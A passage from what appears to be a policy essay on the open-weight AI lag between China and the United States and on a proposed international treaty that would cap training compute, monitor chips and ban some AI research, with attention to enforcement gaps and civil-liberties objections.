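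If Beijing did stop open releases, Kimi K3.1 Pro and earlier releases would remain available, so the effect would appear later. On 3 December, Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 84 days further behind the frontier than Kimi. If American open developers advanced at the frontier's pace, they would pass Kimi's level after about 84 days, and the open-weight lag would be roughly six months instead of three. It could be longer, since some American developers build on Chinese models and methods.

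That would help a government that wanted to keep new capabilities from criminals and small states. It would not limit China's own access, because Chinese labs and the Chinese military could still use whatever the labs built. It would also give the Chinese government control over an important decision about global access.

### A treaty on training and research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, is a detailed proposal for controlling both hardware and ideas. Aaron Scher, one of Tabarrok's critics, wrote it with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped AI from becoming much more capable while leaving existing, safe applications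 in use.

The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers could do runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ if they declared them and accepted monitoring. Further training of an existing model would be capped lower, at 10²³, which matters for open weights because anyone can try to improve a downloaded model. By Epoch's estimate, training DeepSeek's R1 took four times as many operations as the agreement would allow.

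To enforce the limits, governments would move every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. They would also track new chips from the factory. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their maximum speed perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, an undeclared cluster just small enough to be legal would take this long to reach each limit:

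| Limit | Operations | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration required | 10²² | 18 days |
| Ban on further training | 10²³ | 6 months |
| Ban on any training run | 10²⁴ | 5 years |

Better methods would gradually undermine these limits. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8 months, a model at R1's level could be trained within the ceiling after 16 months. The agreement would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. The ban would cover work on more efficient training and on training across many small, scattered clusters. Governments would enforce it through national laws, and inspectors would look for violations using methods such as interviews and protected whistleblower channels.

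Inspectors can count chips, but even a small error could matter. Suppose ten million H100-equivalents exist and inspectors find 99.9 percent of them. The missing 10,000 could complete a banned run of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. A government that secretly assembled them in one cluster would be taking a serious risk, because it would have to hide a large building and its power supply. Hundreds of separate pairs of servers would be easier to hide but much harder to use for one run.

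Research leaves far less to inspect. A government could let inspectors interview its university researchers while a small team worked on better algorithms in a military building. Scher and colleagues propose combining many imperfect checks, which might deter a programme that needs hundreds of people but could easily miss one with ten. The American and Chinese governments also have little reason to trust each other's assurances. Triolo observes that Chinese analysts see the American labs' defence work as proof that Washington is militarising AI, while many Americans regard Chinese labs as effectively nationalized.

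The research ban also threatens civil liberties the most. Regulators would have to read unpublished work, decide which questions computer scientists may study, and perhaps monitor the people most able to break the rules. An American researcher could challenge the ban on much the same grounds as Bernstein, even if a treaty required it, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements can't override constitutional rights. The hardware rules are less intrusive because few individuals own 16 data-centre chips, though universities and small companies do.

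Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist. The agreement also suits only some reasons for a takeover. A government that feared superintelligence in anyone's hands could support it, but one that wanted a lasting lead over China would have to give up that lead. The proposal also predates Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, and a freeze that began in December 2026 would leave published models and their hacking abilities in circulation.

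Triolo suggests a narrower agenda, in which Washington and Beijing would test for dangerous capabilities, require notice before high-risk releases, protect weights better, and report serious incidents. This would take far less surveillance than controlling the whole ecosystem, and each government could start with the labs it already influences. Both countries would get some warning of dangerous releases, though neither would gain exclusive control.
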